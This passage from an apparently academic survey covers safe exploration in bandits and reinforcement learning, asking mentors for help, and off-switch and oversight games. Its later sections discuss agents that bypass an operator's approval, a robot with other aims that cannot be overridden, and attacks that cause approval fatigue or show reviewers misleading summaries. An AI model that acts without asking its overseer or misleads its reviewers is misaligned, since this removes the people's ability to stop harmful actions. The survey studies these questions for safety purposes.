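*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) gives separate algorithms for learners with and without a known safe action. Both add random noise to the estimated rewards and costs, then find the action that would be best if the altered estimates were correct. With a known safe action, the learner moves its choice towards that action until it can certify that the result is safe. This gives regret of order √H and, with high probability, no violations. Without a known safe action, the learner draws several sets of noise and uses the set whose best action has the highest reward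 under the altered estimates. Both regret and violations are then of order √H.

The second algorithm is also much easier to run. Earlier methods that worked without a known safe action had to solve an NP-hard problem in each round, while this one solves a modest number of standard optimisation problems.

Bollini and colleagues also require the learner to be replicable. If two hospitals ran it with the same internal random numbers on patients from the same population, it should very probably make the same sequence of choices in both. Their algorithms achieve this with regret of order √H. Violations are of the same order, or zero if a safe strategy is known. An overseer who has to answer for the learner's choices might value replicability because the choices would depend less on which patients happened to arrive first.

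### Average cost and the cost to one patient

A learner can limit expected cost, even when the arms are unrelated, by randomly mixing a known action with an untested one, as StepMix does under a baseline limit. If the known protocol has an expected toxicity of 0.1, the limit is 0.2, and an untested protocol's toxicity could be as high as 1, the learner can give the untested protocol with probability 1/9. It can raise that probability if the untested protocol proves less toxic than this worst case. For K arms, Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm for limits of this kind has regret of order √(KH) · (1 − r₀)/m.

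Hu and colleagues extend this approach to rewards and costs that depend on a patient's characteristics in complicated ways. Their algorithm fits a cost model to all past data by regression and keeps every model in a given class whose predictions are close enough to the fitted model's. It considers only randomised choices whose expected cost is within the limit under every model it has kept. Among these, it favours choices with a high predicted reward, with bonuses for actions it has rarely chosen and for actions whose cost is uncertain. With finitely many actions, regret is of order √H if the classes of possible models are not too rich.

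Their limit applies to each patient's expected toxicity, so the learner cannot offset a high risk for one kind of patient with a low risk for another. But as with StepMix, the expectation averages over the random choice of treatment, so a patient who receives the untested protocol may face toxicity far above 0.2.

Even without randomisation, many patients' costs can exceed a limit on expected cost. At the best safe dose of 0.833, the expected cost is 0.5. If individual costs vary symmetrically around that average, half the patients have a cost above 0.5.

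*Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) therefore limits the realised cost, the cost that actually occurs. In its model, a higher dose increases both the average and the variability of the cost. The learner must choose a dose that keeps the realised cost within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. In the single-drug example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per unit of dose and δ is 1%. The paper's rule adds 0.1 × √(2 ln 100), or about 0.30, to the slope of 0.6, which lowers the highest permitted dose by a third, to 0.5/0.90 ≈ 0.55.

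The algorithm needs no separate safe action, because a dose of zero has no cost and the slope is known to be at most 1, which implies that doses up to about 0.38 are safe from the start. Its regret is of order √H relative to the best policy under the same limit. That policy gives a dose of 0.55, so the regret does not include the benefit lost by reducing the dose from 0.83.

In simulations with ten different limits, realised costs exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for a method that limited only expected cost. Dragazis and Pacchiano note that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the other method was not designed to control realised costs. They also tested regret on battery data, with current as the dose and temperature as the cost, but leave a thorough study of clinical dosing to future work.

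### SafeOpt and actions reachable through safe steps

Most of the methods so far rely on linear costs. If a known safe action and another action both meet a linear limit, so does every mixture of the two. Where those mixtures are available, the learner can move step by step from the known safe action to the other without breaking the limit, and the best safe action overall is a fair benchmark.

SafeOpt (Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause, 2015) deals with curves of unknown shape. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value at untried points from nearby results, with a range of uncertainty for each prediction. In the original version, the safety limit is a minimum on the reward itself, and later versions allow separate safety measures. The learner starts with a few actions known to be safe and a maximum steepness L for the curve.

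Suppose the cost limit is 0.5, the Lipschitz constant L is 1, and the learner is sure that one action's cost is at most 0.3. Every action within a distance of 0.2 of that action must then be safe. SafeOpt adds those actions to its certified set and repeats the process as it collects data. It tries the most uncertain of the certified actions that might be the best or might help it certify more.

SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe region. Suppose a machine vibrates dangerously between 40% and 60% of full speed but runs smoothly above that. If SafeOpt starts at 20%, it can certify speeds only up to about 40%, even if 80% is safe and far more productive. This is because the steepness rule certifies a new speed only if every speed between it and one already certified is also safe.

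SafeOpt's comparator is therefore the best action the learner can reach from the starting set through safe steps, given that it can measure each action only to a chosen accuracy. With an accuracy of 0.05, for example, a speed with a cost of 0.46 is too close to the limit to certify any speed beyond it. SafeOpt is guaranteed to eventually find an action close to the best reachable one. Amani and colleagues point out that this guarantees convergence but does not bound the regret along the way.

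The best reachable speed may be much worse than the best safe one. Suppose the best reachable speed is 40%, which produces 40 parts an hour, and the best safe speed is 80%, which produces 80. A learner that converges to the best reachable speed then produces only half as much as it safely could. More data will not help, but an overseer who knows that 70% is safe can add it to the starting set, and SafeOpt can then explore the speeds around it.

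## Abstaining and asking for help when harm is permanent

SafeOpt starts with actions that somebody already knows to be safe and explores outwards from them. When harm is permanent, every learner needs such a starting point, because trying new actions to find out which are disastrous could itself cause permanent harm.

The usual regret bounds assume that rewards are bounded, which limits how much a single choice can lose. In reinforcement learning, bounded rewards are not enough, because an action that leads to a state with reward 0 forever, when another would have led to a state with reward 1 forever, loses almost H in total. The methods for baseline limits described earlier exclude such losses by restarting the learner at regular intervals or by assuming that it can get from any state to any other. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim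 and colleagues (2025) point out a less obvious method, comparing the learner only with what a better policy would have received in the states the learner actually reached. A learner stuck in a hopeless state then adds no further regret, because no action there is better than any other. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls such states traps and notes that algorithms designed for low regret in this sense, across a wide enough range of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

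### The Heaven or Hell problem

In the Heaven or Hell problem, mentioned earlier, a learner faces two untried actions, one unboundedly good and the other unboundedly bad. Plaut and colleagues give a version with bounded rewards. One action leads to Heaven, where the reward is 1 in every later round, and the other leads to Hell, where it is 0 forever, but nothing indicates which is which.

A learner that picks the left action with probability p, and the right action otherwise, has an expected regret of (1 − p)(H − 1) if left leads to Heaven and p(H − 1) if left leads to Hell. These add up to H − 1, so at least one is (H − 1)/2 or more. Over 1,001 rounds, every learner has an expected regret of at least 500 in one of the two possible worlds. With unbounded rewards, the expected regret has no upper limit.

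A better algorithm cannot help, because the learner gets its first evidence by taking the irreversible step. If the learner were allowed to decline both actions, doing so would give up Heaven in either world. Any useful guarantee therefore needs a further assumption. Liaw and Plaut assume that the learner can always decline safely and that rewards change gradually between similar situations. Other methods let the learner ask someone for help.

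### Committing or abstaining

In each round of Liaw and Plaut's model, the learner sees an input x, a list of n numbers describing the situation. It can commit, which means running a policy it already has, or abstain for a reward of exactly 0. Committing pays at most 1 but can lose any amount. The model makes three assumptions about it:

- Committing has a positive expected reward at x = 0, which stands for the most familiar situation.
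- The distance of x from 0 measures how unfamiliar the situation is.
- The expected reward of committing changes by at most L per unit of distance.

For example, a clinic might have a treatment algorithm that works well for typical adults, with x measuring how far a patient differs from them. If L is 1 and committing has an expected reward of 1 for the most typical patient, the expected reward for a patient at distance 3 could be anything from −2 to 1. The learner finds out more only by committing, and each result it sees includes random noise. Regret compares the learner's choice for each patient with the better of committing and abstaining.

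Liaw and Plaut use this model to prove the result mentioned earlier, that always acting in the first round can give infinite expected regret. They let the reward for committing be 1 − L × distance. If the first patient is at distance |x|, committing loses at least L|x| − 1 compared with abstaining. The expected loss is therefore at least L times the average distance, minus 1, and some distributions have an infinite average distance.

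One of these is the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has much heavier tails. With L = 1 and a scale of 1, half the patients are within distance 1 and benefit from treatment. But one patient in 157 is beyond distance 100 and loses at least 99, and one in 1,571 is beyond 1,000 and loses at least 999. Each further tenfold increase in distance adds about 1.5 to the expected loss, so the expected loss is infinite.

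The argument also covers algorithms that wait a fixed number of rounds before committing, or that commit at first with some fixed probability. But the argument depends on extreme inputs being common enough. If distances instead follow a normal distribution with a variance of 5, the first commitment loses only about 1 on average, so the risk of ordinary exploration is tolerable.

Caution has limits too. Suppose every input is at distance H, so that one mistake can cost as much as the whole run could earn, and L is 1. The reward for committing is either 1 for every patient or 1 − H for every patient, and the learner cannot tell which until it commits. If it ever commits, it loses H − 1 in the bad case. If it never does, it loses H in the good case. Let q be the probability that it ever commits, which is the same in both cases because abstaining reveals nothing. Averaged over the two cases,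 regret is at least

q × (H − 1)/2 + (1 − q) × H/2 ≥ (H − 1)/2.

So regret grows in proportion to H whatever the learner does. This is the Heaven or Hell problem again, except that the learner can avoid Hell by always abstaining.

### The trusted region

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm explores only where a mistake would be affordable:

1. It draws a ball of radius ln H around the familiar input, which they call the trusted region, and always abstains outside it.
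2. It divides the region into small cubes and records the average reward from committing in each.
3. It stops committing in a cube once the average, plus an allowance for noise and another for variation within the cube, is below zero. Until then it commits.

Inside the region, the learner is optimistic about committing, much as UCB would be. Its extra caution comes entirely from the boundary. With a million rounds the radius is about 13.8, so if L is 1, a single commitment has an expected loss of at most about 14. That loss is serious, but small compared with what the learner can earn over a million rounds.

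The width w of the cubes involves a trade-off. Where committing does average harm g, the learner needs about 1/g² tries to detect it, at a loss of g each, or 1/g in total. In the worst case that matters, g is about w. There are about 1/wⁿ cubes, so finding the harmful ones costs about 1/wⁿ⁺¹. If the average harm in a cube is smaller than w, the learner may never detect it, and it can lose up to about wH over the whole run. The two losses balance when w is H^(−1/(n+2)). Expected regret is then of order

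H^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln H)ⁿ⁺¹ + H × P( |x| ≥ ln H ),

treating L and the noise level as constants. The last term covers patients outside the region whom the learner should have treated.

The number of cubes and the time needed to learn both grow exponentially with n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term falls to 0.1 per round after the following number of rounds.

| Numbers describing each input | Growth of regret | Rounds needed |
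|---|---|---|
| 1 | H^(2/3) | 1,000 |
| 2 | H^(3/4) | 10,000 |
| 5 | H^(6/7) | 10 million |
| 10 | H^(11/12) | 1 trillion |

These figures are optimistic because they leave out the logarithms, which raise the 1,000 in the first row to about 360 billion. The guarantee is therefore mostly evidence that cautious learning is possible, and a hospital could not use it to plan a trial.

The last term can also shrink very slowly. With Cauchy inputs and 500,000 rounds, about 4.8% of patients fall outside the region. If committing would have earned 1 for all of them, the learner loses about 24,000. The radius grows only with the logarithm of H, so halving that percentage takes about 250 billion rounds. Liaw and Plaut note that a designer who knows how heavy the tails are can choose a better radius.

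Liaw and Plaut tested the cautious algorithm on one-dimensional inputs, with up to 500,000 rounds and ten runs per setting. Inputs were either normal or Cauchy, and the reward for committing was either 1 for every input or 1 − |x|. A standard version of UCB for smooth rewards did well in three of the four combinations. It failed badly with Cauchy inputs and a reward of 1 − |x|, where extreme inputs are common and harmful. The cautious algorithm did well in all four. They did not compare it with other cautious algorithms because they found none that suited the problem.

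A trusted region is a set of inputs, such as patients similar enough to those the clinic already treats well, and the learner itself experiments only within it. This differs from a trust set, which contains arms and which the learner may go outside when making recommendations, though it loses some influence by doing so. A trusted region is also weaker than a certified safe set, because committing inside it may well be harmful, though not harmful enough to ruin the whole run.

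### Asking a mentor

A learner that abstains forever in unfamiliar situations gives up whatever it could have achieved there. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the learner ask a mentor, who shows what he would do in the current situation. The learner should do nearly as well as the mentor and ask for help less and less often.

The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the chance of surviving the whole run is the product of the payoffs. The learner never sees these payoffs, because people observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. This objective is much stricter than ordinary regret, because the total added risk, not just the average per round, has to approach zero as the horizon H grows. Over 10,000 rounds, a regret of √H = 100 would be excellent for a bandit,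 but here it would mean catastrophe probabilities that add up to 100, which makes disaster almost certain.

The learner also needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that if the learner copies what the mentor did in another situation, the result is less safe than what the mentor would do in the current one by at most L times the distance between the two situations. For example, the right decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably still nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot.

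This is not enough by itself, because Plaut and colleagues prove that any learner whose questions become rare can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. For example, suppose one number between 0 and 1 describes each patient, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two treatments is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing which is safe in one section gives no information about the next. With L = 1, the wrong treatment can carry a risk of 1 in 40,000 on average. A learner that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds knows the right treatment in at most 1,000 sections. It guesses in the rest, so about 450,000 patients get the wrong treatment. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor never causes one.

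The mentor's policy therefore has to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. An example is the class of rules "B below a certain age, C above it", where only the age is unknown. The class must have finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which it can produce every possible pattern of answers. The inputs must also not concentrate too heavily on a few points. If an adversary can choose the inputs freely, the proof requires a stricter condition, finite Littlestone dimension, which the class of age rules does not meet.

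Plaut and colleagues' learner keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At random times, it asks the mentor what to do and reduces the weights of policies that disagree with his answer, which limits how often it makes mistakes. It also checks whether the mentor has chosen the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation. If not, it asks the mentor and copies his action, which limits the harm from any single mistake.

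The 2024 paper bounds the total added risk by order H^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions by order H^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The 2025 paper extends the method to a wider range of learning algorithms. Its bounds are H^(−1/(2n+2)) for the risk and H^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) for the questions, so the bound on questions is lower but the bound on risk falls more slowly as H grows.

With one feature and a million rounds, the 2025 method asks about 32,000 questions at random and still makes about 32 mistakes. Each mistake is within a distance of 0.001 of a situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If L is 1, each therefore adds at most 0.001 to the risk, for a total of at most about 0.03. More features make both figures much worse, as this table shows for a million rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

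| Features | Questions | Added risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 316,000 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

With ten features, the learner asks about more than half of the patients and still has no useful guarantee.

Plaut and colleagues also extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward when actions can have irreversible effects, a question the 2024 paper left open. They define regret as the mentor's total reward minus the learner's when each runs separately from the same starting state. A learner that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven therefore has a regret of H − 1. They split regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor and the loss from acting worse in the states the learner reaches. If the added risk is at most R in every problem of avoiding catastrophe, total regret is at most (H + 1) ×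 R. Regret is therefore of order H^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), the same as the number of questions. They know of no earlier guarantee of this kind for environments with infinitely many states.

All these results compare the learner with its mentor, so if he would cause a catastrophe, the learner may too. The 2024 paper suggests that people should perhaps avoid an application if no reliably safe mentor exists. The method also requires the learner to measure perfectly how similar two situations are. The 2025 paper calls this a major open problem and says the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

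### Earlier results on asking for help

Kosoy's learner can let an advisor act in its place. The advisor must never enter a trap and must choose an optimal action with at least some small probability. The learner has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It draws one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it has not discarded, and otherwise lets the advisor act.

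This learner can do better than its advisor. In an ordinary bandit without traps, an advisor who acts at random meets Kosoy's conditions, and delegating every decision to him would lead to linear regret. The learner only needs him to rule out traps, and it can then learn which safe action is best.

Kosoy discounts later rewards by a factor γ per round, so 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon H. The bound on regret is of order H^(3/4), and the bound on the number of delegated decisions is only of order H^(1/4). However, both bounds also grow roughly as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses that factor is about 1,000, and the regret bound guarantees nothing until H is around a trillion.

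*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows far more general environments, in which the effect of an action can depend on everything that has happened before. The agent assigns a probability to each world-model in a list that may be infinite. It takes the most probable models until their total probability reaches β, say 99%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value among them. It asks a mentor for help when the mentor might do much better than that value, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

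They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause an event for the first time. Take any event that has not happened yet, such as a patient receiving B and D together. One of the world-models matches reality until this event and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event occurs, no data can rule this model out, so its probability stays a fixed fraction of the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent always considers this model and expects no reward from causing the event. This holds even if the designers cannot describe the event.

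The required pessimism can be extreme. If the true model starts with a probability of 0.01 and the doomsday version with 0.001, β has to be 0.9999 to keep the chance of failure below 10%. Letting the mentor act for a long time at the start can help, because it raises the probability of the true model. The agent is as reluctant to cause good events for the first time as bad ones. If nobody has ever given protocol C, the mentor probably has to give it first.

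Cohen and Hutter also show that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. They do not bound how long this takes, and the calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of models.

### When MixUCB asks an expert

The algorithm in *MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) is much closer to one that a clinic could run. The paper assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and its guarantees also assume that expected reward is a weighted sum of d known features. In each round, the learner finds the action with the highest upper confidence bound, as UCB would. If that action's upper and lower bounds differ by at least a threshold Δ, the expert decides. Otherwise the learner acts alone.

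As long as the confidence bounds hold, any action the learner takes alone is less than Δ worse than the best action. This is because the best action's expected reward is at most the chosen action's upper bound, and the chosen action's expected reward is at least its lower bound. The guarantee is weaker when Δ is larger. For example, a Δ of 0.75 would not stop the clinic's learner from giving D, which is only 0.7 worse than C.

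Experts in this model make mistakes. They choose an action with probability proportional to exp(α × reward), where α measures their skill. In the clinic, an expert with α = 10 gives C to about 94% of patients. One with α = 1 gives C to 34% and D to 17%, so it does hardly better than choosing at random.

The number of questions is at most of order d² log H / Δ², so halving the threshold Δ can quadruple it. This bound requires the learner to learn from the expert's choices, since otherwise it could stay uncertain and keep asking forever. If each question adds an average loss of c, through the expert's errors or his time, the best threshold is of order (d²c/H)^(1/3). With that threshold, MixUCB's regret is no worse than that of LinUCB, a standard version of UCB for linear rewards, provided c is at most of order d/√H. This limit is about 0.1 with ten features and 10,000 rounds. An expert with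 α = 1 would lose more than that in the clinic, 0.29 per patient.

Su and colleagues tested three kinds of answer from the expert. In version I the learner sees only what the expert did, in version II it also sees the resulting reward, and in version III the expert estimates the reward of every action. Each test lasted a few hundred rounds, and they averaged the results over five runs.

On synthetic data with three actions, α = 1 and Δ = 0.75, version I stopped asking for help after about 100 rounds, and versions II and III stopped after fewer than 30. Only version III earned more in total than LinUCB. Versions I and II earned less because their expert chose badly. However, the actions they took on their own never had the very low or negative average rewards that LinUCB had early on.

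They also used three real datasets:

- **Robot feeding.** The learner chose among six ways to pick up pieces of 16 types of food, with Δ = 0.5.
- **Heart disease.** It decided whether each of 297 patients had the disease, with Δ = 0.625.
- **Medical images.** It sorted 120 images into six classes, also with Δ = 0.625.

LinUCB did poorly on these datasets because the rewards are not linear. On the images, even the best linear predictor of rewards, fitted in hindsight to all the data, earned a tenth as much as the best linear classifier. MixUCB did better because experts made some of the decisions and the learner could copy their choices. On the heart data, version I of MixUCB earned more in total than the best linear classifier.

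The expert in both medical tests always gave the correct answer, so MixUCB earned full reward whenever it asked. Su and colleagues did not compare MixUCB with a learner that asks the same number of questions at random times. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for using a good expert than for MixUCB's rule for when to ask.

MixUCB does not solve the Heaven or Hell problem either. Its rewards are bounded and its actions have no lasting effects, so "safe" means only that an action's expected reward is close to the best action's.

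### What each method assumes

| Method | Safe fallback | What it relies on in new situations | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaw and Plaut | Abstaining, with a reward of exactly 0 | Expected reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the learner knows L | The better of committing and abstaining |
| Plaut and colleagues | A mentor who always answers in time | His choices remain nearly as safe in similar situations, and his policy belongs to a known class | The mentor |
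| Kosoy | An advisor who never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | A finite list of hypotheses includes the truth | The best policy |
| Cohen and Hutter | A mentor who would not cause the disaster | The list of world-models includes the truth | The mentor, in the long run |
| Su and colleagues | An expert who usually chooses well | Rewards are bounded and linear | The best action |

A hospital should ask which of these assumptions it can check. Abstaining is safe for a clinic that can refer a patient elsewhere, but leaving an emergency patient untreated may be the most dangerous choice available. Stopping may be similarly dangerous for a self-driving car on a motorway.

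Asking a mentor for help does not require a harmless default action, but the mentor has to be competent and available before the decision is due. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have its own human supervisor. A mentor may also miss a danger that the learner can detect, as a later section discusses.

Smoothness can fail without warning. Two patients may have nearly identical records, except that one is allergic to a drug that would cure the other. A method that treats them as similar will apply what it learned from one to the other, which could be fatal. Plaut and colleagues answer that a good description of the patients would place these two far apart. But whoever builds that description has to know that the allergy matters before the learner treats the allergic patient.

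## When the overseer knows less than the agent, or approves wrongly

Methods in which the agent asks for help assume that the mentor chooses well. A real overseer may permit harm by approving a dangerous action, either because she lacks information that the agent has or because she is biased.

### From the off switch to the oversight game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to allow or stop it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it is unsure what that is. If she always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options. If she makes mistakes, the robot has to weigh her errors against its own. In the earlier example, where an action is worth +10 or −10, suppose she decides wrongly with probability e. When the chance of harm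 is 0.4, waiting is worth 6 − 10e and acting is worth 2, so the robot should wait if e is below 0.4. When the chance of harm is 0.05, it should wait only if e is below 0.05. As an extreme case, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error.

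*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) turns this single decision into a repeated one. At each step the agent chooses to play (act alone) or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. She can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and she oversees, so safety depends on the agent asking. Under the main theorem's conditions, whenever the agent gains by switching from asking to playing, the human does not lose. In the tested version, both receive the same reward, so the theorem is true almost by definition. To define that reward, somebody must also specify which actions are unsafe in each situation, which an uninformed overseer cannot do. In a grid world with lava that the agent had not met in training, the two players learned to ask and oversee near the lava, and violations fell from about 15% to zero. In a second test, on 144 tasks with simulated software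 tools, a language model played the human.

Private information can make it best for an agent not to ask the human, even when the human is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent with code that would delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the agent knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

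| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for approval, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and accept on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent runs the older code at once and waits only with the newer code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best joint plan therefore bypasses the user half the time. Garber and colleagues also show that when the human has more information, or the agent has less, the agent can ask less often under the best plan. But if either side could share everything it had observed, the other could safely make every decision.

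### The warehouse example

Tong adds private information to the game in which the agent chooses to play or ask and the human chooses to trust or oversee. The agent knows how good its proposal is, and the human knows how much she values each outcome. The model is a bandit because an action in one round does not change the physical situation in the next.

In the warehouse example, the robot proposes a fast grasp from a high shelf. Only the robot can tell whether the shelf bracket is failing, but the operator can see what happens afterwards.

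| Outcome | Value to the operator | Probability, failing bracket | Probability, sound bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples | −1,000 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Item drops | −700 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Normal pick, instability later | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Faster pick, slight misalignment | +200 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Faster pick, no incident | +500 | 0 | 0.80 |

The grasp is worth −840 on average if the bracket is failing and +430 if it is sound. The operator puts the chance of a failing bracket at 30%, so for her the grasp is worth

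0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49.

She would therefore let the grasp proceed even if the robot asked. Asking costs 100, so the robot does not ask.

Now suppose both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard. The operator can then infer from a request that the bracket is failing, and she stops the grasp. The robot does not know her values and assigns a 50% chance that she would want a hazardous grasp stopped. Asking during a hazard is therefore worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. The chance of a hazard is 30%, so the gain over never asking is 0.30 × 320 = 96.

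Under this shared understanding, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance that she would want the grasp stopped is above 100/840, or about 0.12, regardless of her own estimate of the hazard. Without it, the robot asks only if her estimate is also above 430/1,270, or about 0.34. Hers is 0.30, so the robot does not ask. Tong attributes the additional, avoidable harm under the second rule to the lack of a credible way to warn her. By the same calculation, a robot with a good safety record could be harder to stop, because the record lowers her estimate further below the threshold.

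A request works as a warning only if the robot does not ask at other times. If it asked before every grasp, the operator would go back to her estimate of 30% and approve. Frequent requests also tire people out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause "approval fatigue" or to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. It also cites Microsoft's argument that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human reviewer.

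The solution relies on the robot and the operator sharing a reward. A robot with other aims could act without asking the operator, and in this model she cannot override it when it does.

### How repeated rounds can close the gap

Over several rounds, the operator can learn from what she sees. With the figures above, a single grasp from a failing shelf is enough to make her oversee from then on. Even the mildest outcome, a normal pick followed by instability, is twice as likely with a failing bracket as with a sound one, so it raises her estimate from 30% to 46%, above the threshold of 34%. But that first grasp loses 840 on average, and if someone was standing in the aisle, overseeing later cannot undo the harm.

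Learning takes longer when outcomes are less telling. Tong shows that the average number of grasps needed lies between

L/η and (L + M)/η.

L is the distance from the operator's current estimate to the threshold, measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). η is the average evidence from one grasp, and M is the most evidence that one grasp can add. Suppose a failing bracket causes a visible fault 20% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time. If the operator's estimate starts at 5% and the threshold is still 34%, she needs between 51 and 67 hazardous grasps on average to reach it.

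The robot can speed this up by asking every time it detects the hazard. Tong assumes that the operator takes a request into account only from the next round. The first request therefore reduces the payoff by 100 without stopping the grasp. After that, she is certain of the hazard, and if she minds it, she stops every such grasp. If each round counts for a fraction γ of the one before, this policy is better than never asking when the chance that she minds is above 0.12/γ, or about 0.13 for γ = 0.9.

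This policy is not necessarily the best one, because if the operator does not mind the hazard, the robot still loses 100 in every round by making a pointless request. Tong does not compare the policy with learning from accidents, and leaves open how best to combine the two. The operator also has to know the robot's rule for asking, since otherwise she could not conclude anything with certainty from a request. Training operators in what a request means may therefore matter as much as improving the robot's sensors.

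### Evaluators who are biased where it matters

Tong's operator uses her limited knowledge well. Other approvers err systematically, possibly only in the cases that matter most. In *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) study a learner that sees scores from several evaluators instead of the true reward. Each evaluator may be truthful in harmless contexts and biased in critical ones, so a good record on routine cases is weak evidence of reliability in critical ones.

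Suppose ten reviewers score the clinic's treatments, and all of them are reliable for mild cases. For severe cases, eight prefer B and two prefer C. Either C is better by 0.3 and the eight are biased, or B is better by 0.3 and the two are biased. The scores are the same in both cases, so the learner cannot tell which is true. If it gives C to a share p of severe patients, it loses 0.3 × (1 − p) per severe patient in the first case and 0.3 × p in the second. Whatever p is, at least one of these losses is 0.15 or more. If one patient in five is severe, that is at least 300 lost recoveries over 10,000 patients, and the loss grows in proportion to the number of patients.

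Taking the average, the median or a majority vote does not help unless the learner can assume that most reviewers are honest about severe cases. Ghasemi and Crowley state a theorem to this effect, but its printed proof has a gap because it gives the biased evaluators the same scores in both worlds. All the evaluators would then agree in one world and split in the other, so the learner could tell the worlds apart. The proof can avoid this problem by having the honest and biased groups swap roles, as in the example above and in the paper's own introduction.

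The learner needs some information that does not come from the evaluators. In the model, an audit reveals whether the chosen action really was good, and each round has the same small probability p of an audit. The proposed algorithm, CESA-LinUCB, uses the audits to learn in which contexts each evaluator is reliable. It then gives more weight to scores from evaluators it expects to be reliable in the current context. Its regret is of order

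√( vH/p ) + d√H + εH,

ignoring logarithms. Here d is the number of features that describe a context, and v is the VC dimension of the pattern of bias, so more complicated biases cost more. An evaluator counts as reliable if its bias is at most ε.

Only the first term depends on the audit rate. With 20 features, v is 21 if a straight boundary separates the contexts in which an evaluator is reliable from the rest. Ignoring constants, the first term over 10,000 rounds is about 2,050 with audits in 5% of rounds and about 4,600 with audits in 1%. To halve it, the overseer has to audit four times as often. More auditing does not reduce the last term, which is 100 over the same 10,000 rounds for ε = 0.01 and grows in proportion to the horizon.

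Trusting a biased evaluator is a worse mistake than ignoring an honest one, because it leaves an error in the learner's estimates that more data will not remove. Ignoring an honest evaluator only wastes some data. Ghasemi and Crowley therefore recommend that the learner be slow to trust evaluators.

The simulation used to test CESA-LinUCB had ten evaluators. Two were honest, three were truthful in half of all contexts and reversed the rewards in the other half, and five gave almost every action top marks. Standard LinUCB had linear regret, and a version that used the median score did even worse. CESA-LinUCB's regret levelled off at around 100. It failed to learn which evaluators to trust when audits covered less than about 1% of rounds. Its performance improved steeply as coverage rose to about 5%, but little beyond that.

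The 5% figure comes from synthetic data in which the mix of evaluators was fixed and nobody could corrupt the audits. It would probably be too low if critical cases were rare. If one patient in 100 is a severe case and the hospital audits 5% of patients at random, it audits only one severe case per 2,000 patients. A hospital that suspects its reviewers are biased on certain cases should concentrate its audits on those cases.

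### Telling an overseer when to trust the AI

An overseer can also approve wrongly because she cannot tell when the AI's opinion is better than her own. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) proposes a separate learner to advise her. The learner uses the details of the case and both opinions to estimate the best answer, then marks each opinion as one to trust or not. It does this for each case, so it may advise a doctor to trust the AI's opinion on one patient and her own on the next.

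They ran it on recorded decisions from three earlier experiments, about speed dating, releasing defendants and diagnosing bowel lesions, and report rewards 10% to 38% higher. In the bowel data, endoscopists with AI assistance were right about 85% of the time, and the best of three bandit algorithms about 96%.

The gains would probably be smaller in practice. A different algorithm did best on each dataset, and an overseer would not know in advance which one to use. On the bowel data, the worst of the three was right only about 75% of the time. The datasets also seem to contain many repeated cases. The 8,619 diagnoses cover 504 lesions, or about 17 per lesion. In the dating data, the AI was right in exactly 70% of trials in each of three groups, which suggests that the participants all judged the same set of profiles. A bandit that sees the same case many times can learn the answer to that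 case, which would not help with a new patient. Henrique and Santos leave testing whether people would follow the indicator to future work, and note that their method assumes immediate and accurate feedback on every decision.
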